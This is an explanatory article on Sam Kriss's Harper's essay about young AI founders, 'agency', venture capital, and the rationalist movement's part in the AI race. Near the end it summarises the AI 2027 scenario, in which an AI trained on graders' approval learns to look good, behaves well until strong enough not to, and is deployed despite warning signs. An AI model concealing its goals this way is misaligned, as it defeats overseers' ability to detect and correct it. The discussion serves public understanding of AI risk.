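# Sam Kriss's Harper's essay "Child's Play" on young AI founders in San Francisco

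## What the essay is, who wrote it and whom it portrays

"Child's Play: Tech's new generation and the end of thinking" is a satirical report by the British essayist Sam Kriss on the young people who were founding artificial-intelligence companies in San Francisco in 2025. *Harper's Magazine*, an American monthly, published it in the March 2026 issue. It was online by 20 February, when the user ramimac posted a link to it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* gives its length as 9,000 words, and Gazetteer SF's *Who (allegedly) runs tech?* gives it as 10,000. Harper's billed it as reporting; in the contents note on Magzter's page for *Harper's Magazine* (2026), Kriss "reports from San Francisco".

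He made the trip in September. The year must have been 2025, because Cluely, the company at the centre of the essay, launched only that April.

The essay centers on four people. Kriss begins and ends with Roy Lee, who co-founded Cluely. In between, he profiles Eric Zhu, who had recently turned eighteen; Scott Alexander, a blogger who has warned for years that AI could end in disaster; and a prankster who posts online as Donald Boat. Kriss uses them to argue that investors have stopped paying for skill and now pay for "agency", the Silicon Valley word for a disposition to act without waiting for permission or agreement.

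### Sam Kriss

Kriss came to the subject from political and cultural criticism. The New Inquiry's *Sam Kriss* page lists the essays he wrote for that left-wing American magazine between 2013 and 2015. They include "Manifesto of the Committee to Abolish Outer Space" and "Book of Lamentations", which reviews the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry as if it were a new dystopian novel.

Kriss kept a blog called Idiot Joy Showland until 2021, then started Numb at the Lodge on the newsletter platform Substack. The sinologist Geremie Barmé recounts this history in China Heritage's *Sam Kriss on his Zombie Era*. Barmé first came across Kriss in September 2016, through a *New York Times* essay on a decaying capsule tower in Tokyo. The newspaper's magazine published Kriss again in December 2025, on the tics of AI-written prose, so he was already thinking about the technology before "Child's Play"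 appeared.

Two habits from Kriss's earlier work matter for reading the Harper's piece. He likes to write in voices that aren't his own, as in the essay that Barmé reprints, which opens with a zombie's monologue in teenage internet slang. He also sometimes invents sources, including a theologian.

### The billboards and Cluely

The essay opens with the advertising on San Francisco's streets. Kriss finds billboards for B2B services, meaning software that one company sells to another, and hardly any ads for food, phones or cars. An outsider can't understand the slogans, which he calls "an aggressively alien nonsense".

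Kriss's description of the billboards is accurate. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026), a radio report from the following month, collects lines such as "Agents don't work without evals". Louise Mozingo, who runs the urban design programme at Berkeley and has studied the tech sector for years, told the reporter she had no idea what the signs were for. It is less clear whether such billboards are new. In the Hacker News discussion, which frontpage mirrors, one commenter remembered incomprehensible billboards in the city from the early 1990s. Others observed that the Washington metro carries advertisements for fighter-jet engines and that every billboard in Los Angeles is about Hollywood. But Kriss cares less about the jargon than about the passer-by the advertisers have in mind, who is starting a company. He juxtaposes the billboards with the people who live on the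 pavement beneath them, and soon returns to those people.

The essay also portrays Chungin "Roy" Lee of Cluely, who had been notorious for about half a year when Kriss met him. As a student at Columbia University, Lee had built a program called Interview Coder with a classmate, Neel Shanmugam. Software firms often test job applicants by giving them a programming puzzle over a video call. Interview Coder took the puzzle from the applicant's screen, had an AI model solve it, and displayed the answer in a window that screen-sharing didn't pick up. Lee filmed himself using it in an interview with Amazon and put the video online, and Columbia suspended him.

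In April 2025 Lee and Shanmugam launched Cluely with the slogan "cheat on everything" and $5.3 million of seed money, a company's first substantial outside investment. In June the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led a further $15 million round. Both sums are venture capital, which investors put into young companies expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Lee also publicised a revenue figure that turned out to be false.

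Cluely follows a video call and whatever is on the user's screen, passes both to an AI model, and displays suggestions about what to say. Kriss calls it "a janky, glitching interface for ChatGPT and other AI models", in a passage reprinted in Front Porch Republic's *Seeds, Scribes, and Jeremiahs*. He pictures its customers as office workers in their thirties with sales calls to get through. A reporter for The Verge who tried the program in the spring of 2025 also found it slow and not much help.

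Kriss is oddly lenient about all this. He writes that everyone in the city's cafés is already using AI to do their jobs, and that he has peered at their screens to check. He also sees nothing special in hype without a working product. Investors once put $120 million into Juicero, which sold a Wi-Fi-enabled juicer for fruit sachets that people could squeeze just as well by hand. The loathing that Cluely attracts therefore seems out of proportion to him, and he looks for a larger reason for it.

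### Agency and the permanent underclass

According to Kriss, many people in the San Francisco tech scene expect a "bifurcation" in which AI makes a few people unimaginably rich and everyone else useless. They think the useless will form a "permanent underclass" that never has worthwhile work again and ends up like the people now muttering on the city's streets.

The argument is roughly that the tech industry used to reward intelligence and expertise, or liked to think it did, but AI now does a growing share of the work that required them. Kriss mentions that AI writes a quarter of the code at big firms like Google, a figure Google's chief executive had already given in October 2024. On this view, once AI is far more capable than any person, the gap between a genius and an ordinary beer drinker will matter about as much as the gap between two ants, so anyone who reasons or creates for a living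 is finished. The people who prosper will be those with agency, which AI supposedly lacks.

Kriss writes that highly agentic people "drive like bulldozers through whatever's in their way". The opposite is "mimetic", which means copying what other people want and do. He reports that interviewers at tech companies commonly ask candidates which of the two they are, and that "mimetic" is the wrong answer. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?* on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun treats this vocabulary as part of a new Silicon Valley lexicon. An NPC is a "non-player character", a background figure in a video game who only follows a script.

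Kriss sets out this whole chain of belief in his narrator's voice, with no quotation marks and few reminders that other people hold it, a technique novelists call free indirect style. It is easy to misread in a magazine article, so anyone who quotes the essay has to work out whose opinion each sentence expresses. The blogger at hsu.cy copied out the passage on agency and warned readers that Kriss meant it sarcastically. A Hacker News commenter took the line about bulldozers as a plain claim about the industry and began to worry about software security.

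Kriss also visits Cluely's office, which reminded another commenter of Sugar Ape, the fatuous style magazine in the British sitcom *Nathan Barley*. Kriss jokes that Lee, whom Silicon Valley admires for needing nobody's instructions, made software "that told people what to do".

### Eric Zhu

Eric Zhu started earlier than Lee, doing business online while he was still at school. His clients wanted to talk during working hours, so he took their calls in the school bathroom. He told Kriss that he had talked a counsellor into excusing him, and that he bought hall passes, the slips that let American pupils leave a lesson, from drug dealers. Soon he was on a video call with a US senator about regulating technology. He set up a $20 million venture-capital fund. The police once raided the bathroom looking for the dealers while he was on a call with an investor. The school eventually threw him out,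 and he moved to San Francisco.

Zhu is the only source for this story in the long extracts that Slashdot printed. Kriss tells parts of it, including the size of the fund, in his own voice, which makes them sound more certain than they are. The senator, the raid and the $20 million are best read as Zhu's account of himself.

Zhu's current company, Sperm Racing, is easier to confirm. It stages races between sperm cells for spectators, and the Paris Review published an essay on its "World Cup", *If You Build It, Will They Come?*, in August 2026. When Kriss asked Zhu why he, of all his classmates, had started a fund, Zhu said he had been bored. He thought anyone could do the same.

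### Scott Alexander and the rationalists

After describing people racing to build things with AI, Kriss has dinner with Scott Alexander, who is afraid of where the race is going. Alexander is a psychiatrist who has blogged under that name since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and since 2021 at Astral Codex Ten. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a roughly month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another. They eventually reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies out in one of them.

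Alexander had written about the strangeness of San Francisco before Kriss, who treats the city mostly as comedy. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco*, from about 2023, describes driverless cars and early commuters and compares the city to "a summoning circle", used to call up things that nobody may be able to send back.

Alexander is the best-known writer among the rationalists, a movement centred on the Bay Area and the online forum LessWrong. Its members try to improve human reasoning and have warned about AI for about twenty years. Kriss's introduction to them, which a philosophy blogger excerpted in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), is fast and rude. He does not settle whether they are a major intellectual movement or a few overlapping groups of friends. He describes them as throwing out every existing way of acquiring knowledge and starting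 again with a single formula, Bayes's theorem.

Bayes' theorem is a rule for adjusting how strongly one believes a claim after seeing new evidence. It multiplies the claim's earlier probability by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall. The result is the probability one should now give the claim. Rationalists do treat this as a model of good thinking, but Kriss's phrase "starting from scratch" is an exaggeration, since they borrow heavily from psychology, economics and statistics.

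He then writes that, using the theorem, they "discovered" in the mid-2000s that a rogue AI might wipe out all life. The blogger added the quotation marks around "discovered", which Kriss had left off, as he usually does.

### Donald Boat and the return to Lee

Donald Boat has no company. Gazetteer SF describes him as a fringe personality on X (formerly Twitter) with a dog for an avatar. He became briefly famous by baiting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, into buying him a gaming computer. Other people in tech then began sending him things. Kriss thinks they did so only because Altman had gone first and they didn't want to miss out, and he sees the episode as a crude, small-scale version of how venture capital works.

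Kriss met Boat at a Cheesecake Factory. Boat said that he never used the computer and considered video games a waste of time. He had spent the money from his moment of fame on tickets to see the band Oasis, and on that trip to Los Angeles he ended up in a poker game with some arms manufacturers, whom he annoyed. Start-up employees kept writing to him, hoping to benefit from his following, and one offered to fly him to the French Riviera. He still had a low opinion of the industry, telling Kriss, "They have too much money and nothing going on."

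Late in the essay, Kriss returns to Roy Lee and compares him with the other two young men, Zhu and Boat. A reader copied the passage into the comments at Moontower, a Substack newsletter. Kriss thinks Zhu and Boat have something in their lives besides agency, and Lee doesn't. He sees everything Lee does as a means, with "a great sucking void where the end ought to be". Lee had told him that all he wanted was to hang out with his friends, and Kriss believed him. He traces the wish to the year Lee spent alone after Harvard withdrew its offer. Instead of making friends the way other people would, Lee went up to strangers and asked if they wanted to start a company.

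This is the most sympathetic thing Kriss writes about Lee, and also the most speculative, because he infers from a few conversations that Lee is lonely and uses that to explain his career. Lee doesn't seem to have minded much. According to Gazetteer SF, he tried to use the attention to his advantage.

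## Does Silicon Valley reward "agency" over skill?

In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Kriss concludes from the young men he met that some investors, among the richest people in the world, had stopped rewarding particular skills and were rewarding people "simply for having agency". This did not seem like a good idea to him.

Only some of the steps in Kriss's argument are his own. The people around him believe in a coming bifurcation, after which agency will be the only scarce human quality left. In the passage that hsu.cy copied out, Kriss jokes that machines lack agency because an AI can't draw on "whatever unpleasant childhood experience" makes a founder so hungry. He finds the theory ridiculous, but his argument doesn't depend on it being true, because investors who believe it will pay for agency anyway.

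Kriss then looked at what agentic people did, and decided that agency had less to do with doing things than with "constantly chasing attention online". If he is right, investors are paying for publicity when they think they are paying for initiative, and a good deal of money goes to people who have no particular skill. He needs to qualify his claim with "as far as I could tell", because he is generalising from a handful of people. Eric Zhu doesn't fit the description very well, since taking business calls in a school bathroom, if it happened as Zhu tells it, is hardly a bid for attention.

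### Boat's free computer and the investors' arithmetic

Kriss describes how Donald Boat got a gaming computer out of Sam Altman as "a brutally simplified miniature of the entire VC economy". Altman was responding to public baiting, so his purchase was no evidence that Boat deserved a computer. Yet once others had followed Altman, Boat seemed to have the support of important people, although no one had learned anything new about him. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy those who chose before them, assuming that somebody earlier must have known something. The San Francisco scene would call it mimetic. In Kriss's model, then, the people who pay for agency show very little of it themselves, because they follow one another.

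The model leaves out what investors get in return. Boat's benefactors got a little reflected fame, but a venture capitalist gets shares, which are worth more on paper when the next investor buys in at a higher price. The company can also use the new money to hire engineers and so become worth backing. Copying others can therefore make sense even for an investor who has no idea whether the product is any good. One Slashdot commenter described a cynical version, in which the first investor puts in $20 million, goads other rich investors into pushing the valuation to a billion, and sells. A commenter in the Hacker News thread that ramimac started made the milder claim that most venture capitalists can't judge a start-up on its merits, so they ask whether the founder can hype it well enough to sell the next round. Neither commenter offers supporting figures.

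Investors also have a more respectable defence, which is that one large success can make up for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of twenty companies and nineteen of them fail completely. If the twentieth returns $40 million, the fund has doubled its money. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a bet is worth making when the chance of success times the return multiple is greater than one. A company with a 5 percent chance of success would have to return more than twenty times the investment if it succeeded.

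The successes are also large enough to matter. *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a legal study of venture capital, reports that venture-backed start-ups make up less than a quarter of one percent of new businesses but accounted for 47 percent of stock-market listings from 1995 to 2018. A commenter in ramimac's thread applied the same reasoning to fraud, arguing that investors need only one con artist in twenty to become wildly successful before getting caught, and that they count as victims of the others.

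The arithmetic is a good reason to put up with failures, but it doesn't support picking the twenty companies by how famous their founders are unless fame raises the chance of success or the size of the win.

### What Andreessen Horowitz saw in Cluely

Andreessen Horowitz thought that Silicon Valley rewarded agency over skill. Two of the firm's partners recorded a podcast with Roy Lee in June 2025, and its published description comes close to confirming Kriss's accusation against investors. In *Building Cluely*, Kim, Torenberg and Lee (2025) asked whether virality could be "the entire product" and promised to explain why it was Cluely's moat, the industry's word for what keeps competitors out. a16z's *Why We Invested In Cluely* (2025) covers early traction, distribution (getting a product in front of potential users) and momentum.

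The partners would say this is a skill, and they have a point. Many AI start-ups build on the same few models, so a rival can copy their software quickly, but a well-known name is harder to copy. Lee was certainly good at making himself known. People watched his launch video, which showed him on a date, with a display feeding him facts about the woman across the table. Fortune reported that he later said dates were "not a real use case for the product".

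Lee took the same approach to reporting revenue. Young software companies usually measure it as annual recurring revenue, or ARR, which projects subscribers' current payments over a year. In July 2025 Lee told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that Cluely's ARR had doubled in a week to $7 million. In March 2026 he admitted on X that this was false. According to TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley's hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*, which carries the opening of a Bloomberg report, Lee wrote that he had taken a cold call from "some woman asking about numbers". He called his answer "the only blatantly dishonest thing I've said publicly online" and gave the true figure as $5.2 million.

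He had overstated revenue by about a third. At the launch price of $20 a month, $5.2 million a year equals roughly 22,000 subscribers, which isn't bad for a company a few months old. But the corrected figure also comes from him, and he made up the first one. The lie can't have won him Andreessen Horowitz's money, since the firm had invested the month before.

Other founders stretch the same measure more carefully. In Fortune's *Let's talk about ARR* (2025), six venture capitalists said founders were counting pilots, one-time deals and contracts that customers hadn't yet activated toward ARR. One blamed the pressure to keep up with the few AI companies that had quickly reached $100 million. This supports Kriss's case more than Lee's fib does, because it shows that even founders with a serious product have a reason to manufacture momentum when investors reward it.

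Cluely is still in business. It has dropped the slogan "cheat on everything", now sells itself as a conventional AI assistant for meetings, and is based in New York. Lee's fame brought in the money and the first customers, but the company now has to sell a fairly ordinary product to people who may never have seen the video.

### What the praise of agency means

Psychologists used "agency" to mean a person's capacity to direct their own life long before engineers applied the word to software, though Kriss makes it sound like a euphemism for shamelessness. Nitsuh Abebe, in a New York Times piece excerpted in oook.info's *Agents and Agency*, cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines having agency as being able "to influence and control outcomes through assertive individual action".

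In the start-up world, the idea is older than the current word. The investor Paul Graham wrote in 2009 that a good founder is "relentlessly resourceful", and Eric Weinstein, then at an investment firm, popularised "high agency" on a podcast in 2016. Weinstein meant someone who, when told something is impossible, starts thinking about how to get round whoever said so. Graham thought founders needed more than the force of Kriss's bulldozers, because they meet new problems, can't tell beforehand how hard those problems are, and so have to keep trying different approaches. On this view, a founder needs both skill and the agency to use it.

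Peter Steinberger is a good example of someone with both agency and skill. The Austrian developer had already spent about a decade building a software company when he released OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent carry out tasks for its user, without waiting for a large laboratory to make one. He got a great deal of attention for it, but people were already using it. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and that OpenAI hired him to lead its work on personal agents.

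Lee's own argument about which abilities will matter from now on appears in a Cluely advertisement that one of the Hacker News commenters quoted in despair: "The future won't reward effort. It'll reward leverage." Leverage here means how much a person gets done for each hour of their own work, and Lee wants people to use AI for as much as possible. Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Cheat on Everything* calls this outlook "AI maximalism". In 404 Media's *The Man Who Wants AI to Help You Cheat on Everything*, Lee said that Cluely would feel like cheating at first, but "if we win, nobody will think this is cheating".

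The same thing happened with pocket calculators. Teachers once worried about them, and now no one accuses an engineer of cheating for using one. A calculator helps an engineer because the goal is a sound bridge, which doesn't depend on who did the sums. But employers use job interviews to tell candidates apart, and they can't do that once every candidate uses Interview Coder. Lee said in KTVU's *21-year-old Ivy League dropouts raise millions, launch Bay Area AI startup* that people were using Cluely to gain the upper hand. They lose that advantage once the other side installs the program too.

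Programmers make a stronger case for agency, unrelated to cheating. In ramimac's thread, a lead developer argued that the drive to do something had always mattered most, while expertise and competence were "force multipliers" that people could acquire along the way. The developer said that people who plan everything first may produce fewer bugs, but lose more time than they save. AI strengthens the case because a first attempt now takes so little effort. The developer had recently asked a model for a shader, a small program that computes how things look on a screen, got one that worked, and learned how shaders function by changing it.

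It's a believable account of how people learn, though, as the developer partly concedes, some work benefits from careful planning. A broken payment system does more harm than a broken shader, which only spoils a picture. Another commenter, who thought "agency" was mostly a willingness to impose risks on other people, contrasted an engine, which confines a series of small explosions, with somebody throwing hand grenades around a public square.

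### Were founders always like this?

Several readers thought Kriss had mistaken an old habit for a new one. Founders "have always been delusional risk takers", one programmer wrote in the same thread, but added that investors used to demand a working prototype. A Bay Area reader commenting at Moontower agreed that the valley had long hyped products beyond what they could do, and thought the hype was louder now because investors were putting in more money, faster. On Slashdot, one commenter cited Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, and another replied that this was 45 years ago. The example doesn't fit either side well, because Apple needed both Jobs's salesmanship and Wozniak's ability to design a computer.

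Some evidence supports the part about money. In 2018, Anil Dash, a technology executive and blogger, raised $30 million for his company Glitch in a Series A, usually the first large round after seed money. It was among the biggest Series A rounds for a consumer product. *VC Didn't Use to Work Like This* (Dash, 2026) reports that the median Series A in America was nearly $20 million by September 2026, so investors can now put an amount into an ordinary company that would once have been extraordinary.

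However, the largest funding rounds Dash cites went to accomplished researchers, which counts against Kriss. Yann LeCun, who won computing's highest award for his work on neural networks, started AMI Labs with a seed round of a billion dollars. David Silver, who led the Google DeepMind team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, more than fifty times what Cluely raised in its two rounds of 2025. jasmi.news also lists $100 million salaries among the signs of the boom in San Francisco, and offers that large went to AI researchers whom rival laboratories wanted to poach.

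Kriss's conclusion is therefore wrong about where most of the money goes. Investors are paying more for rare expertise than they ever have. His conclusion is more plausible for small, early investments in consumer products, where a few million dollars is little money for a large fund and a founder's following is one of the few things anyone can measure. Silver also raised his money without a product or a published roadmap, but his investors relied on his record of having done something difficult.

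### How the claims about AI have aged

"Child's Play" puts AI's share of the code at Google at a quarter, which was out of date before Kriss reached San Francisco. Google's chief executive had given a figure of well over 30 percent in April 2025, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Kriss has admitted that the essay's talk of an AI bubble also dated quickly. One Slashdot commenter took the teenage founders as the last stage before a crash, as in the dotcom years, but seven months later investors were handing out billion-dollar seed rounds. A crash may still come, but nobody could have used teenage founders like Eric Zhu to predict when.

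These changes make the scene's first premise, that AI will devalue expertise, look less silly than it does in Kriss's essay. The second premise, that initiative and judgement will stay human, is harder to defend. In *Are You 'Agentic' Enough for the AI Era?*, Akshay Kothari, a co-founder of the software company Notion, told Zeff (2026) that agents might get "pretty good" even at taste, which his company prides itself on. Kothari said that "eventually, the only thing left for humans is agency."

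Even that is doubtful if agency only means acting without asking first, because software already does this. Axios describes Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents post on their own. If agency means chasing attention online, as Kriss suspects, it was among the first things people automated.

If AI takes over the work of achieving goals, people are left only with deciding what to want. Kriss thinks Lee lacks this ability, so Lee would be poorly equipped for the future he is promoting.

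The belief in a permanent underclass also has a logical problem. If superintelligence makes differences in intelligence negligible, it should make differences in agency negligible too. Agency would then protect nobody for long, and people would need to own a share of the machines. This may be why everyone is in such a hurry to get rich before it is too late. Whether everyone else would be destitute depends on politics. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a country could automate millions of jobs and still keep a safety net that left society stable. Calling the underclass "permanent" assumes that no government will do this.

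### Who will understand the machinery?

In a March 2026 interview with Will Stephenson for Harper's, Kriss also worried that nobody will be left who understands the infrastructure. A commenter had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier, in the most admired comment in ramimac's thread. The people who keep the power grid running or write compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can execute, don't get viral fame. If capable young people conclude that getting noticed brings more rewards than deep expertise, fewer of them will spend the years it takes to learn such work. "You can't survive a steady erosion of mastery," the commenter wrote. Another added that nobody can hire mastery on demand, because someone has to develop it first.

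One reply was that there had never been a golden age of masters. The power grid grew out of boiler explosions and burned-down towns, and engineers learned from each disaster. The history is sound, but somebody still had to understand why the boiler had exploded, so the worry remains. Others pointed out that it has never been easier to learn how an operating system works, and that hobbyists now publish systems far more advanced than the first version of Linux, the operating system that now runs most of the world's servers.

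Having a reason to read the material may matter more than having access to it. Paul Taylor recalls in the London Review of Books that as a child in the 1970s he played a Star Trek game on a university computer until someone showed him the source code and let him tinker with it. The developer with the shader learned in a similar way. But that developer is also content not to understand some AI-written modules as long as they work, and a programmer who works this way all day will learn rather little despite shipping a lot of software.

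The early results are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in April that companies that had rushed to prove that agents could write code as well as engineers were "drowning in an endless backlog" of it. Code that no one has had time to read is close to what Kriss fears. Better models may clear the backlog, but then the greater danger would be that people depend on machines to explain their systems, rather than that the systems break down.

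The agency craze is harder to blame for how the industry pays people. One programmer in ramimac's thread looks after a venture-funded web page that works about half the time. The programmer earns a lot more than a friend who maintains a bank's mainframe in COBOL, a language from 1959.

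## How the essay treats people who fear AI

Of the four people Kriss profiles, only Scott Alexander is known for being afraid of AI. Kriss also portrays him as having the least agency of the four, and quotes him saying over dinner that he had "never once actually made a decision" in his life. In *Open Thread 422*, a weekly post on his blog, Alexander replied that he would rather have said that life mostly doesn't present itself as a series of explicit decisions. He added that he couldn't remember the conversation perfectly and that Kriss had the tape recorder.

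Alexander thought the essay was "basically fine". He had agreed to appear in it, and he described his corrections as mostly quibbles about emphasis. Kriss calls the people at the dinner Alexander's "acolytes", but Alexander would have said "friends" and, in one case, "wife". Kriss also describes Alexander fetching crackers for the cheese spread and murmuring that he would open them "so you will have crackers and be happy". Alexander was almost sure he had said this to his two-year-old, but later added that Kriss remembered it differently.

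A more serious correction concerns Kriss's claim that rationalists think they must abandon every existing way of acquiring knowledge. The Harper's fact-checker asked Alexander whether this was true. He "emphatically" said it wasn't, and the magazine printed it anyway.

Kriss builds his account of the fear on that sentence. In the passage that Delight Springs reproduces, he goes straight from Bayes's theorem to the danger of a rogue AI, which he calls "their overriding concern ever since". The fear is older than the movement, though a reader of the passage would suppose that it came out of the formula. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine was cleverer than people, each machine could design a cleverer one, until human intelligence was left far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist movement, started an institute devoted to superhuman AI in 2000. He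 wanted to build it at first, but came to see the danger over the next few years. He began his long series of essays on reasoning in 2006, partly to produce readers who could follow the argument about AI.

Rationalists did take from Bayes a willingness to put probabilities on things that have never happened. *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post about an exchange with a New York Times reporter, explains that probability isn't only for coin tosses and the weather, and that one can assign "subjective" probabilities to an AI catastrophe too. This position is coherent, but the probabilities are hard to check. A weather forecaster can compare a thousand forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do that with the end of the world, so two people who start from very different probabilities may go on disagreeing for a long time.

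The phrase "overriding concern" is about right for Yudkowsky but too strong for Alexander's readers. Alexander's reply to Kriss advertises a seminar in Prague on aligning superintelligence, on behalf of "the European branch of our conspiracy". But it also carries a job advertisement from someone with a grant from the blog who wants to make artificial snake food so that fewer mice and rats are farmed for it.

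Alexander's list is the only substantial reply from a prominent rationalist, and LessWrong users seem not to have responded to the essay. At The Motte, a forum that grew out of the discussions around Alexander's old blog, a few people posted short comments, some of them admiring. One objected that Kriss notices only the agentic people who chase attention on social media and misses those who do good work without caring about fame. The complaint was about the founders, but it also applies to the rationalists, because a dinner party shows little of what AI safety researchers do all day.

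### Termites and cults

Kriss writes that "Rationalists, like termites, live in eusocial mounds." Biologists call a species eusocial when most of its members give up breeding to serve the colony. The joke has some basis, because many Bay Area rationalists share large group houses. In ramimac's thread, one commenter chuckled at the line, while another quoted it as proof that the whole piece reeked of contempt.

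In the extracts that Slashdot printed, Kriss also jokes that Alexander "would probably have a very easy time starting a suicide cult". The joke is about how much Alexander's readers trust him, but it is closer to the truth about the rationalist movement than Kriss's tone suggests. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, had already covered the subject in more detail in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a reported article published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups that had gone badly wrong. The most notorious is the Zizians, whom the authorities have linked to several killings.

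Brennan interviewed people who had been in or near such groups. Yudkowsky's essays gave newcomers the impression that they could learn to think far better than other people and so help save the world. Some arrived, found the rationalists they met fairly ordinary, and went looking for someone who could teach them to think that well. The groups that went wrong tended to cut themselves off from outsiders and spend a huge amount of time on one another's psychology. Fear of AI made this worse, since people who think the future of humanity depends on their small group will put up with a great deal from it.

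None of these groups formed around Alexander, whose readers mostly know him through his writing online. Brennan's evidence concerns isolation and high stakes, and a popular blogger who works in psychiatry doesn't create those conditions by himself. Kriss's joke treats the famous man at the dinner table as the danger, but by Brennan's account the danger was in small households that few people had heard of.

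### Did the warnings start the race?

Alexander told Kriss that in theory rationalists think the AI companies are "potentially destroying the world and are evil and we hate them". In practice, Kriss writes in the passage Slashdot quotes, the whole industry is "essentially an outgrowth of his blog's comment section". He adds that a movement that considers AI incredibly dangerous "somehow" ended up generating an arms race, although Alexander had explained to him how it happened. Alexander said that many of the founders thought "I don't trust anybody else with superintelligence", and decided to create it themselves and do it well.

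The line about the comment section can't be literally true, because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Alexander didn't start his first blog under that name until 2013. It would fit the rationalists better than the industry. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces rationalist writing to the comments on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. Yudkowsky spun LessWrong off from that blog in 2009. The claim behind the joke is the most important thing Kriss writes about the movement, and the record supports much of it.

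Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer for LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis reached Peter Thiel, their first big investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also invested, after Yudkowsky's essays had convinced him of the danger.

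Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor, didn't trust Google with it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They launched OpenAI with several others that December. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the rationalists, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

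A group of OpenAI's staff lost confidence in the company's approach, left, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. In a statement posted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* on LessWrong, Anthropic said its "whole reason for existing" was to increase the chance that AI goes well.

People who feared AI founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two began because someone distrusted an existing laboratory. Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor. Safety research also contributed to the race. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which they meant as a step towards making it do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, a product that ordinary people could use.

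"Generating" is still too strong a word. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto, none of them rationalists, trained a neural network on graphics chips made for video games and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google and Facebook were soon hiring the leading people in the field, and in 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and a reported $10 billion more in 2023, far more than Open Philanthropy's grant. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. At least some of these firms would probably have developed the technology even if Yudkowsky had worked on something else. Rationalists probably brought the race forward, perhaps by some years, and they strongly influenced who would run it.

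In February 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky considers OpenAI's launch a disaster. Alexander criticised OpenAI's plans on his blog within days of its launch. In 2022 he compared the relations between AI companies and AI safety people to a world in which oil executives and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Kriss presents the paradox as something an outsider spotted over dinner, but Alexander, his host, had been complaining about it in public for years.

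Anthropic's founders would answer that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should be among those building it. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether the founders stay careful once they have investors, and on how much a new laboratory speeds up the others, which nobody can measure well. This kind of reasoning is popular. In a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, one reader called the idea that the big players would voluntarily hold back "a completely obvious non-starter". Another agreed, with an argument that would lead people to race harder the more dangerous a weapon seems. This reader wrote that if nuclear weapons didn't exist, America should get them as soon as possible, because a rival might be working on them in secret.

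### Whether they are right to be afraid

If the rationalists did start the AI race, that is a reason to distrust their strategy, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong about the danger. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb in 1939 because he feared a German one. The Germans never came close to building one, but the bomb was as dangerous as he had thought.

Kriss takes *AI 2027* as the best statement of that prediction. This is a fair choice, since Alexander helped write it and it makes detailed claims. The scenario starts with a company handing its research over to AI. The company trains its systems by rewarding results that look good to graders, so a system may learn to look good without acquiring the goals the graders had in mind. If it understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. By then the company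 has warning signs, but a Chinese competitor is a few months behind, and in the worse of the two endings the company carries on.

A sceptic could dispute any of these steps, and Kriss disputed the first. According to Alexander, the essay's assessment was that AI was "hitting a wall" in September 2025. Alexander had told Kriss about some of the problems AI agents were having, and worried that readers would think he agreed about the wall, which he didn't. Kriss's objection was a serious one, because the rest of the scenario can't begin unless AI gets good at research, but it hasn't held up. AI systems kept improving through 2026, and they now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

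Even in 2025, a stall in AI progress would only have postponed the problem. It would have had no bearing on whether training gives AI systems the goals their makers want, or on whether a company would stop if it had doubts. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller answer in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argued that institutions adopt even very capable technology slowly, leaving people time to build in controls. Their argument is open to dispute, but it is about AI, while most of Kriss's portrait of Alexander is about the people he associates with.

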